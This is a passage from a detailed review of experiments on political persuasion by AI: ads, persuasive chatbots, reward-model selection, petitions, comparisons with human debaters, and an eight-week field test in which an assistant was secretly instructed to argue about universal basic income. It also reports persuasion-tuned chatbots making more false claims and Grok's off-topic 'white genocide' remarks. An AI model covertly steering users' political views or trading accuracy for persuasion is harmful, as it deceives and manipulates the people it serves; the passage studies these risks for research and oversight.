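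Last-click counts were less misleading when the only question was whether a campaign was worth its cost. On that question, they gave a different answer from the experiment in 12–20% of campaigns. The study compared campaigns for different products and audiences. Clicks might be a better guide when a company compares two texts for the same product, but the study did not test this.

Clicks on ads, like clicks on headlines, are even weaker evidence about beliefs. In politics, a model like AdLlama would probably be most useful for ads that ask for donations, since these succeed only if people click. For ads meant to change minds, a developer would have to train the model on measured changes in opinion instead of clicks, as researchers have done with chatbots.

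### AI-made political ads

Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) describes an August 2024 test that measured the effect of AI-made ads on opinions. Political agencies made 15 short videos and images about abortion, meant to influence people's choice for president. They used four methods, ranging from little or no AI to AI doing most of the work. The test compared the ads with a placebo in surveys of 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states.

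The group concludes that AI-assisted ads can match human-made ones, but not consistently. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Fear Not Humans, AI Is Not Here for Your Campaign Job*, the most persuasive ads were those that AI generated and a person reviewed only at the end.

This ranking is weak evidence because each method had only about four ads. If all four methods were equally good, the ads' true effects might still have a spread of 0.34 points, like those of the 2020 presidential ads. With about 2,400 viewers per ad and the SD of 15 points assumed earlier for individual answers, each ad's estimate would also have a sampling error of about 0.3 points. Under these assumptions, the best method would beat the worst by about half a percentage point on average by chance alone, which is large compared with the average 2020 ad's effect of 0.85 points. The agencies' skills may also have mattered,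 since Higher Ground Labs reports that teams with more AI expertise did better.

Higher Ground Labs also has an interest in the result because it funds political technology companies and runs a program that promotes AI among Democratic campaigns. That program benefits from the claim that AI ads caused no backlash and are safe to try, but not from the admission that they sometimes did worse.

If AI ads are about as good as human ones, campaigns can afford to test more of them. The agencies had a budget of $7,500 per video, while one of the research partners described making AI content with two hours of work. Showing an ad to 2,400 survey respondents would still cost $6,000, at the $2.50 each that Hewitt and colleagues assume. If AI ads were free to make, a campaign with the budget to make and test ten agency videos could test about 22 AI ads instead. With the values from the Senate campaign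 example, its expected selection gain would rise from 27% to about 33%.

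## Chatbots trained and prompted to persuade

Meta trained AdLlama on clicks, whereas Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models on measured changes in political opinion. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compares this training with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive, such as using a larger model, giving it a better prompt or telling it about the person it is talking to.

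### Nine minutes of argument

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with statements about a political issue, discussed the issue with a model by text, and then rated the statements again. The model argued for a position chosen in advance, on one of 707 issues in areas such as healthcare, immigration and national security. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

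The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points on an agreement scale. These points aren't comparable with the vote shares in the studies of election ads, and many people have weaker opinions about a policy than about a presidential candidate.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also wrote static 200-word messages. Conversations were more persuasive than these messages by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, so the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points. A text that participants could read in a minute therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Part of the remaining third may come from length rather than interaction, since seven replies can contain much more material than one short message.

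Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were too small to reliably detect a relative gain as large as the 41% found for GPT-4o.

A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first experiment. Among those who had talked with GPT-4o and answered the follow-up survey, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

### What each change gained

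The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect. Where the researchers give no percentage, the figure is the gain divided by the average effect of 9.4 points or, for OpenAI's update, by the older version's 8.6 points. The changes in the four rows after computing power are part of post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training on text.

| Change | Gain in points | Relative gain |
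|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a static message | 2.9–3.6 | 41–52% |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 17% |
| OpenAI's own update of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 41% |
| Reward model that picks replies, open models | 2.3 | 25% |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) | 3% |
| Reward model that picks replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 7% |
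| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 | 27% |
| Personalization | 0.4 | 5% |

The researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training to isolate the effect of size. Among these models, ten times as much computing power added 1.8 points. Size had no clear effect among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own unpublished ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although both probably took far more computing power to train. The March version also moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a little over what the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

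Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and most of the others were based on theories of persuasion. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points. Moral reframing, which links a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views, are both well-known techniques, but they did worse than the basic prompt. As with election ads, theory predicted poorly what would work.

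Of the changes that clearly increased persuasion, personalization had the smallest effect. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. More elaborate versions used the participant's age, party and other traits to train the model or choose its replies. No method added more than one point, which fits the weak results for tailored one-off messages.

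The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if it combined the best options. They used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then measured the actual effect of the 500 it ranked highest. Because each prediction came from other participants' data, luck should not have inflated the result much. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, 69% more than the average. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 points, compared with an average of 15.2.

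The 69% selection gain is much larger than the 24% estimated earlier for a survey test of five presidential ads, but it is measured against an average that includes small, weak models no serious campaign would use. Compared with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which anyone could use, the gain is about 35%.

### How the reward model chose replies

The reward model works like a message test inside the conversation, with predictions in place of survey respondents. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person would change their mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment). The reward model scored each reply, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

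A total gain of 2.3 points over seven turns is about a third of a point per reply. With perfect scoring, the best of 12 replies would be 1.63 SDs above average, so the selection-gain formula implies that the SD of the replies' effects multiplied by the reward model's reliability was roughly 0.2 points. If the chatbot had written 100 replies each time instead of 12, the total gain would have risen to about 3.6 points, assuming that the replies' effects add up and that the scores remain reliable for unusual replies. AdLlama's reward model shows that this reliability is not guaranteed.

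The formula also helps explain why commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. They also say their method probably understates what a reward model could do, because the reward model chose only among replies written with the same prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B is an open model small enough to run on a laptop. The reward model raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with few resources could build highly persuasive chatbots this way. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model needed a large one to choose its replies. An independent group would have to train its own reward model, pay for tens of thousands of conversations and measure their outcomes.

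Training models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations made them almost no more persuasive, perhaps because many of those conversations used ordinary arguments that happened to reach receptive people. How much someone changes their mind depends on their mood and openness as well as on the argument. The reward model learned from all the conversations, including the failures, so it could average out some of this noise.

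### More facts and more falsehoods

Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger. The number of claims explains an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all the versions tested.

They also checked whether the claims were true. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers count as accurate.

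However, several changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table's accuracy figures for the prompt are for the two most persuasive models, GPT-4.5 and the newer version of GPT-4o.

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 |
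| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a large open model to make up facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

With the facts-and-evidence prompt, for example, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than ten with the others. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. Participants in those 500 therefore read an average of about 6.6 false claims, compared with 0.9 overall, but also about 15.5 true ones, compared with 4.7.

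The largest drops in accuracy exaggerate the evidence that selecting arguments for persuasiveness selects for falsehood, a conclusion often drawn from these results. The 12.5-point drop came from an update whose purpose and methods are not public, and the drop with the facts-and-evidence prompt came from an instruction rather than from selection. Of the changes in the table, only the reward model picked replies for their predicted effect on opinion, and it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy.

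False claims also don't seem to be what persuades people. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and versions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones and adds false ones. If so, selecting for persuasiveness favors making more claims, and false claims increase as a side effect.

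This is only partly reassuring, because the process doesn't penalize false claims either. In a later study of human and AI persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also couldn't tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. A developer who selects only for persuasiveness will therefore get whatever accuracy the model happens to have.

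Removing the false claims might reduce persuasion only slightly, though. At 0.3 points per claim, deleting the 6.6 false ones from the most persuasive conversations would lower the effect from 15.9 points to about 14. That assumes each claim causes 0.3 points, which no one has tested directly. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot make the same number of claims with and without a fact-checking filter. They would also need to test much stronger selection than the best of 12 replies, since a small loss of accuracy could grow as selection gets stronger.

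### Real candidates

The same mix of persuasion and inaccuracy appeared in experiments on real elections. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the US experiment had 2,306 participants, and the researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

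Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The chatbot supporting Trump moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, according to the website Brewminate, which also reports average shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland. Broockman and Kalla's idea that persuasion depends on what voters already know could partly explain the smaller US shifts, since few politicians are as familiar as Trump.

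These shifts are on a 100-point scale, and a shift needn't change a vote. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee of an earlier version objected that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people crossed the midpoint. Another referee noted that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. The risk of falsehood therefore depends on which side a chatbot argues for as well as on how hard its developer optimizes it. In the US, the less accurate chatbot was also less persuasive. This is consistent with the British results, but it doesn't prove that falsehoods fail to persuade, because the two chatbots had different audiences.

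### A winning prompt that stopped winning

Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested newer models in August and November 2025 on 19,145 Americans. The chatbots argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. The main outcome was the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, and neutral answers didn't count.

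In the August experiment, the chatbots raised this share by 20.3 percentage points on immigration, while a real advocacy video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the video on that issue with a blank page, so the researchers compared the chatbots with an ad from a similar earlier study, which had an effect of 9.7 points. They reweighted that study's participants to resemble their own, which cut the ad's effect to 5.9 points, a large correction for two samples that differed only slightly. Without the reweighting, the chatbots' lead on this issue is 40% rather than 130%.

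The comparison uses only one video per issue, and it favors the chatbots because people gave them much more attention. The median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The comparison is still useful to a campaign that can get people to talk for that long.

Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive on average, and Grok 4 was usually the least. The researchers also gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or the same information prompt that had worked best in the British experiments. The table shows the effects in percentage points, averaged over both issues.

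| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The prompt had no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it reduced GPT-5's effect by 46%. The November estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but the drop is probably real because GPT-4.1 also did clearly worse with this prompt in August. A campaign that had adopted the prompt because of the 2025 results and then switched to GPT-5 would have made its chatbot much less persuasive without knowing it.

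Testing models and prompts separately would also have missed one of the two best combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model on average, but GPT-5 with the plain prompt did just as well as Claude with the information prompt. Keeping the gains from testing may therefore require new tests whenever the model changes, which adds to the cost.

Chen, Kalla and Le had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for urging people to do something, such as calling their representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging. Named sources and numbers were not associated with opinion change, which conflicts with the British finding about factual claims. These are only correlations, though, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already been persuaded.

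### Getting people to sign

Changing an opinion is often only a step towards getting someone to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots tried to get participants to sign real petitions on causes such as protecting trees, ending child poverty and restricting facial recognition. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on the petition's website and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind it. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling.

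The chatbots raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organizations an extra 4.9% of a bonus payment, or about eight pence. They clicked slightly more often on a tedious task that raised money for the cause, but this result depended on the child poverty petition.

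The versions that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three types of prompt, and across these 15 versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18.

Correlations based on so few versions are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so the data don't rule out Tappin and Hewitt's guess of 0.5 for surveys and the field. Noise also pulls the estimates toward zero, especially in the first experiment, which had only about 430 people per version. O'Keefe's much larger review found that messages that do better on attitudes usually do better on behavior too.

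Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. The versions that participants said they learned the most from also changed attitudes the most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning was not positively correlated with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second experiment, providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

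This makes sense if the two outcomes involve different people. The chatbots mostly changed the attitudes of participants who hadn't supported the cause, and mostly got signatures from those who already had. Supporters don't need more facts about pig farming, though they may need a push to fill in the form.

All eight strategies increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The most effective let the model combine all the others, and the next most effective got people to plan when and how they would act. The strategies' effects on attitudes varied far more in relative terms, from 0.02 to 0.25 SDs.

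Chance also explains part of the range for signing. The researchers' test for differences between strategies implies that noise accounts for about 31% of the variance among the eight estimates. After correction for this noise, the top strategy's expected effect is about 22.5 points, only 14% larger than the average strategy's. The relative spread is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for election ads.

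An organization that chose its strategy by measuring attitudes could easily have picked the fact-based one. After the same correction, that strategy's expected effect on signing is about 17.3 points, 12% less than the expected effect of a strategy chosen at random. Optimizing for the wrong outcome can therefore be worse than not optimizing at all. Choosing a strategy by its effect on signing would have gained little here, because every strategy worked fairly well.

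### Debaters and canvassers

A persuasive chatbot may still be no better than a skilled person. The 2026 study of human and AI persuaders compared the two in 18,978 text conversations. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both given the information prompt from the 2025 experiments. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, people who finished in the top tenth of a tournament among 1,154 such recruits, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

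| Persuader | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Debaters made 54% more factual claims after coaching, but their improvement could be due to chance.

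The tournament selected persuaders the way a message test selects messages. Its winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than ordinary people, a gain of 53%, but selection alone probably doesn't explain this. The study estimates that persuaders in the same category differ by an SD of only about 0.7 points. At that spread, picking the top tenth with a perfect test would add only about 1.2 points. The winners also had about three hours of practice and much better pay.

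Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to similar lengths and speeds, the AI had an estimated lead of 0.0 points over coached debaters (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It also made 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The AI apparently found more arguments than a champion debater in the same time, rather than much better ones. The test is imperfect because it changed both length and delay, and because a developer could optimize a chatbot specifically for short messages. Still, it gives little support to the idea that these models have discovered unusually powerful ways to phrase arguments. It also suggests diminishing returns, since the unrestricted AI made three times as many claims for an extra 4.2 points.

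For donations, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 explain what a donation would achieve. They based this approach on research on persuading people to act, rather than reusing the prompt that worked best on attitudes. They compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Canvassers normally work face to face, though, and may be much less persuasive in a text chat.

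In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Of those who had discussed policy issues, 2,782 responded, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's advantage had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The donation participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

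## An eight-week field test of a persuasive chatbot

In nearly every chatbot experiment described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot meant to change their minds. People who use a chatbot to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet rarely have conversations like that. Velez and colleagues tested how much a chatbot can persuade people in ordinary use, when it can argue its position only if the subject comes up.

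The study addresses the fear that an AI company could secretly instruct its chatbot to influence users. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice because they were off topic, but a subtler instruction might influence users without anyone noticing.

### The hidden instruction

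The researchers built their own AI assistant, with web search, voice and a choice between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first used the assistant for about four weeks to get used to it. On August 4, 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

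- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI).
- 632 people kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI with a chatbot in the final survey.

In the hidden instruction, the researchers told the assistant to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, money or taxes and to add one or two sentences for or against UBI. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday topics. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

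### Ten times less than one conversation

The final survey asked three questions about UBI, and 2,566 people answered. The table shows how far each treatment moved people towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The last row counts only whether people supported a UBI of $1,500 a month.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
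|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined | 0.034 SDs (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SDs (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Yes-or-no support | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered a one-sided test, which gives P = 0.025, but the lower end of the two-sided interval is just below zero. On the yes-or-no question, the data are compatible with no effect or with a small effect opposite to the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also detected no effect, and no sign that one was building.

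The difference between the two treatments is much more certain, because even the upper end of the interval for the covert treatment, 0.069 SDs, is a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The comparison favors the open conversation in one respect, because participants answered immediately after it, while people in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. In the British experiments with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the open conversation's effect would fall to about 0.14 SDs, still four times the covert effect.

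### Who received the message

The covert group had 92,308 conversations, and the assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them. Four in ten participants never encountered the subject.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen UBI mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% of the group without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

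Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%. Other political subjects came up even less often, with immigration in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

But by a broad definition, participants had about 18 conversations each in which they wrote something that could have led to UBI, and the assistant raised it in only 11% of those. A company willing to be less discreet could therefore reach more of its users even if they didn't talk about politics more often.

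### Adjusting for exposure

The 0.034 SDs is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never heard an argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers couldn't simply compare them with the control group. People who discuss jobs and money with an assistant may differ from people who don't, and their opinions might have changed anyway. Instead, they made the following adjustment:

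1. Start with the average effect on everyone the researchers assigned to the covert assistant, 0.034 SDs.
2. Work out how many more people heard an argument because of the instruction. The share of people with whom the assistant argued its assigned side at least once was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group than in the other two. This is less than 60% because the assistant sometimes mentioned UBI without taking its side.
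3. Assume that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard such an argument, and that it didn't stop anyone from hearing one. The whole 0.034 must then come from the 51%.
4. Divide 0.034 by 0.51. The result is about 0.067, or 0.068 with unrounded figures.

The adjustment makes the estimate larger but no more certain. Its interval runs from 0.000 to 0.136 SDs.

It also shows that incomplete exposure explains less than half of the gap. Reaching everyone would have doubled the covert effect, but one open conversation would still have been about five times as persuasive.

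### Why it did so little

Most of the remaining gap probably exists because the assistant said so little about UBI. Sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The average participant had just over two covert conversations, and so read roughly 120 words about UBI in eight weeks. Many of the arguments against UBI also began by conceding its benefits.

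Some of the effect had probably faded, too. The covert assistant's effect was 0.099 SDs among people whose conversations included an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SDs among those who had one in the seven days before it. The researchers warn against treating these comparisons as causal, since participants' own behavior determined who was in each group, but fading would produce this pattern.

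It is unclear whether more mentions would have helped. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each would provide. The top third then averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, 2.4 times the bottom third's 0.78, but were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't work, because if every conversation added the same amount, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SDs, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 0.04.

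Secrecy doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They had secretly told it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 SDs relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had nearly vanished after nine. So a hidden instruction can persuade people once the conversation is about the relevant subject, as it is when a voter asks a chatbot about a ballot measure.

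### What users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SDs) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it (0.11 each). Each difference is about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale and only just significant after correction for multiple tests.

They trusted the assistant no less than the other participants did, and they sent about as many messages. This is weak evidence about whether real customers would leave, because the researchers paid participants to stay active. On the other hand, participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information, and every weekly survey asked them about UBI, so an assistant that kept mentioning it would stand out more to them than to ordinary users.

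Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 SDs higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chat about autumn. That made it about 12 times as noticeable as the covert assistant, and it was ten times as persuasive. If suspicion and persuasion generally rise together, a company couldn't make its chatbot much more persuasive without alerting users. But two treatments are too few to establish this pattern, and a model trained to persuade discreetly might be an exception. Outside auditors could catch a covert campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions, since the persuasion has to appear in its answers.

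### How far the result applies

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to talk, the home page steered them towards economics, and few people hold firm views on UBI. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the test probably reduced the effect. The researchers changed only the instruction, which was deliberately restrained. They didn't give the models the post-training that made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments, or steer web searches towards biased sources. Participants had also used the assistant for only about four weeks when the persuasion began, while many people have used their usual chatbot for years.

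In a test on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, one open conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SDs with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, compared with 0.36 in the main experiment. Studies using paid panels may therefore overstate how much even an open conversation moves other voters. Another possible reason for the smaller effect in the main experiment is that participants had answered a UBI question almost every week, which may have made them stick to their earlier answers.

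### Reach against persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that reach matters more because it varies far more than persuasiveness does. Some content reaches a hundred times as many people as typical content, but hardly any is a hundred times as persuasive. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has a larger total effect than a very persuasive one with an ordinary audience. The modest differences in persuasiveness between election ads are consistent with this argument.

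The argument is less reassuring about AI companies because they already have the audience. If 10 million voters used an assistant with a hidden instruction like this one, an effect of one percentage point would change the answers of 100,000 of them. The interval around that estimate runs from 160,000 answers changed in the opposite direction to 370,000 changed in the intended one.

A campaign has no such audience and must pay to start each conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet changed opinions about as much as videos did. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for an immigration policy. The increase was about 13 points immediately afterward and about 5 points five weeks later.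 The researchers then ran small trials of getting people to talk to a chatbot and compared the cost with that of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ad on Meta inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| Same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 |

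The last figure depends almost entirely on the assumed share of the video's effect that would remain in a real YouTube ad. Survey participants have to watch the video, so the researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median estimate was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At their prices, the cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share, so it falls to $50 at 2% and to about $7 at 14%.

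They made no such reduction for chatbots, even though they counted anyone who typed a single message as having had a conversation. The chatbots are therefore cheaper only if ads lose about 98% or more of their effect outside the survey. A loss that large is possible, since Hewitt and colleagues assume an even higher cost of $200 per vote for television, but it is a poor basis for concluding that chatbots are more cost-effective.

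The main difficulty is getting people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad with the $1 reward, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the ad is about 0.044 points, slightly less than the 0.05 points per viewer assumed for a YouTube ad. Under these assumptions, a conversation has 100 times the effect of viewing a YouTube ad, but too few people have one for the chatbot to have a larger average effect.

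Better models change this only slowly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that newer chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than a campaign video on immigration. If that advantage lasts, it would cut the cost per persuaded voter by a third, but it wouldn't make voters more willing to start a conversation with a chatbot.

### When people ask about elections

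The persuader doesn't face this problem when people raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. About 0.74% of conversations on the platform Velez and colleagues built concerned the midterms.

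These shares rose steeply as the vote approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures.

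A hidden instruction could do most harm in the last few days before a vote on a ballot measure. Even conventional campaigns persuade people about ballot measures. An instruction active only in those days would also have far more opportunities to persuade than the UBI instruction did, and its effect would have little time to fade. The eight-week experiment shows that slow, incidental persuasion on a side issue is weak, but it didn't test persuasion just before a vote.

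Anthropic has an interest in showing that people use Claude sensibly, and Claude's users may not resemble ChatGPT's. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) also finds that people seek information rather than recommendations, but it relies on Anthropic's data too. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters do want the chatbot to choose. Higher Ground Labs (2026) mentions a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but does not describe the poll's methods.

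Campaigns can also try to influence these answers by changing what chatbots read. Higher Ground Labs reports that in California's June primary, chatbots relied heavily on local nonprofit news, Ballotpedia profiles and the state's page of candidate statements. Only one of the four candidates for governor it tracked had contributed to the state's page. It advises campaigns to fill such pages with detailed material. It gives no evidence that doing so changes votes, but the method is cheap and reaches people while they are deciding.

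### Campaigns that use AI openly

Voters dislike the idea of a campaign's chatbot contacting them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign getting in touch about an issue they cared about. The study randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether it used a human or a chatbot.

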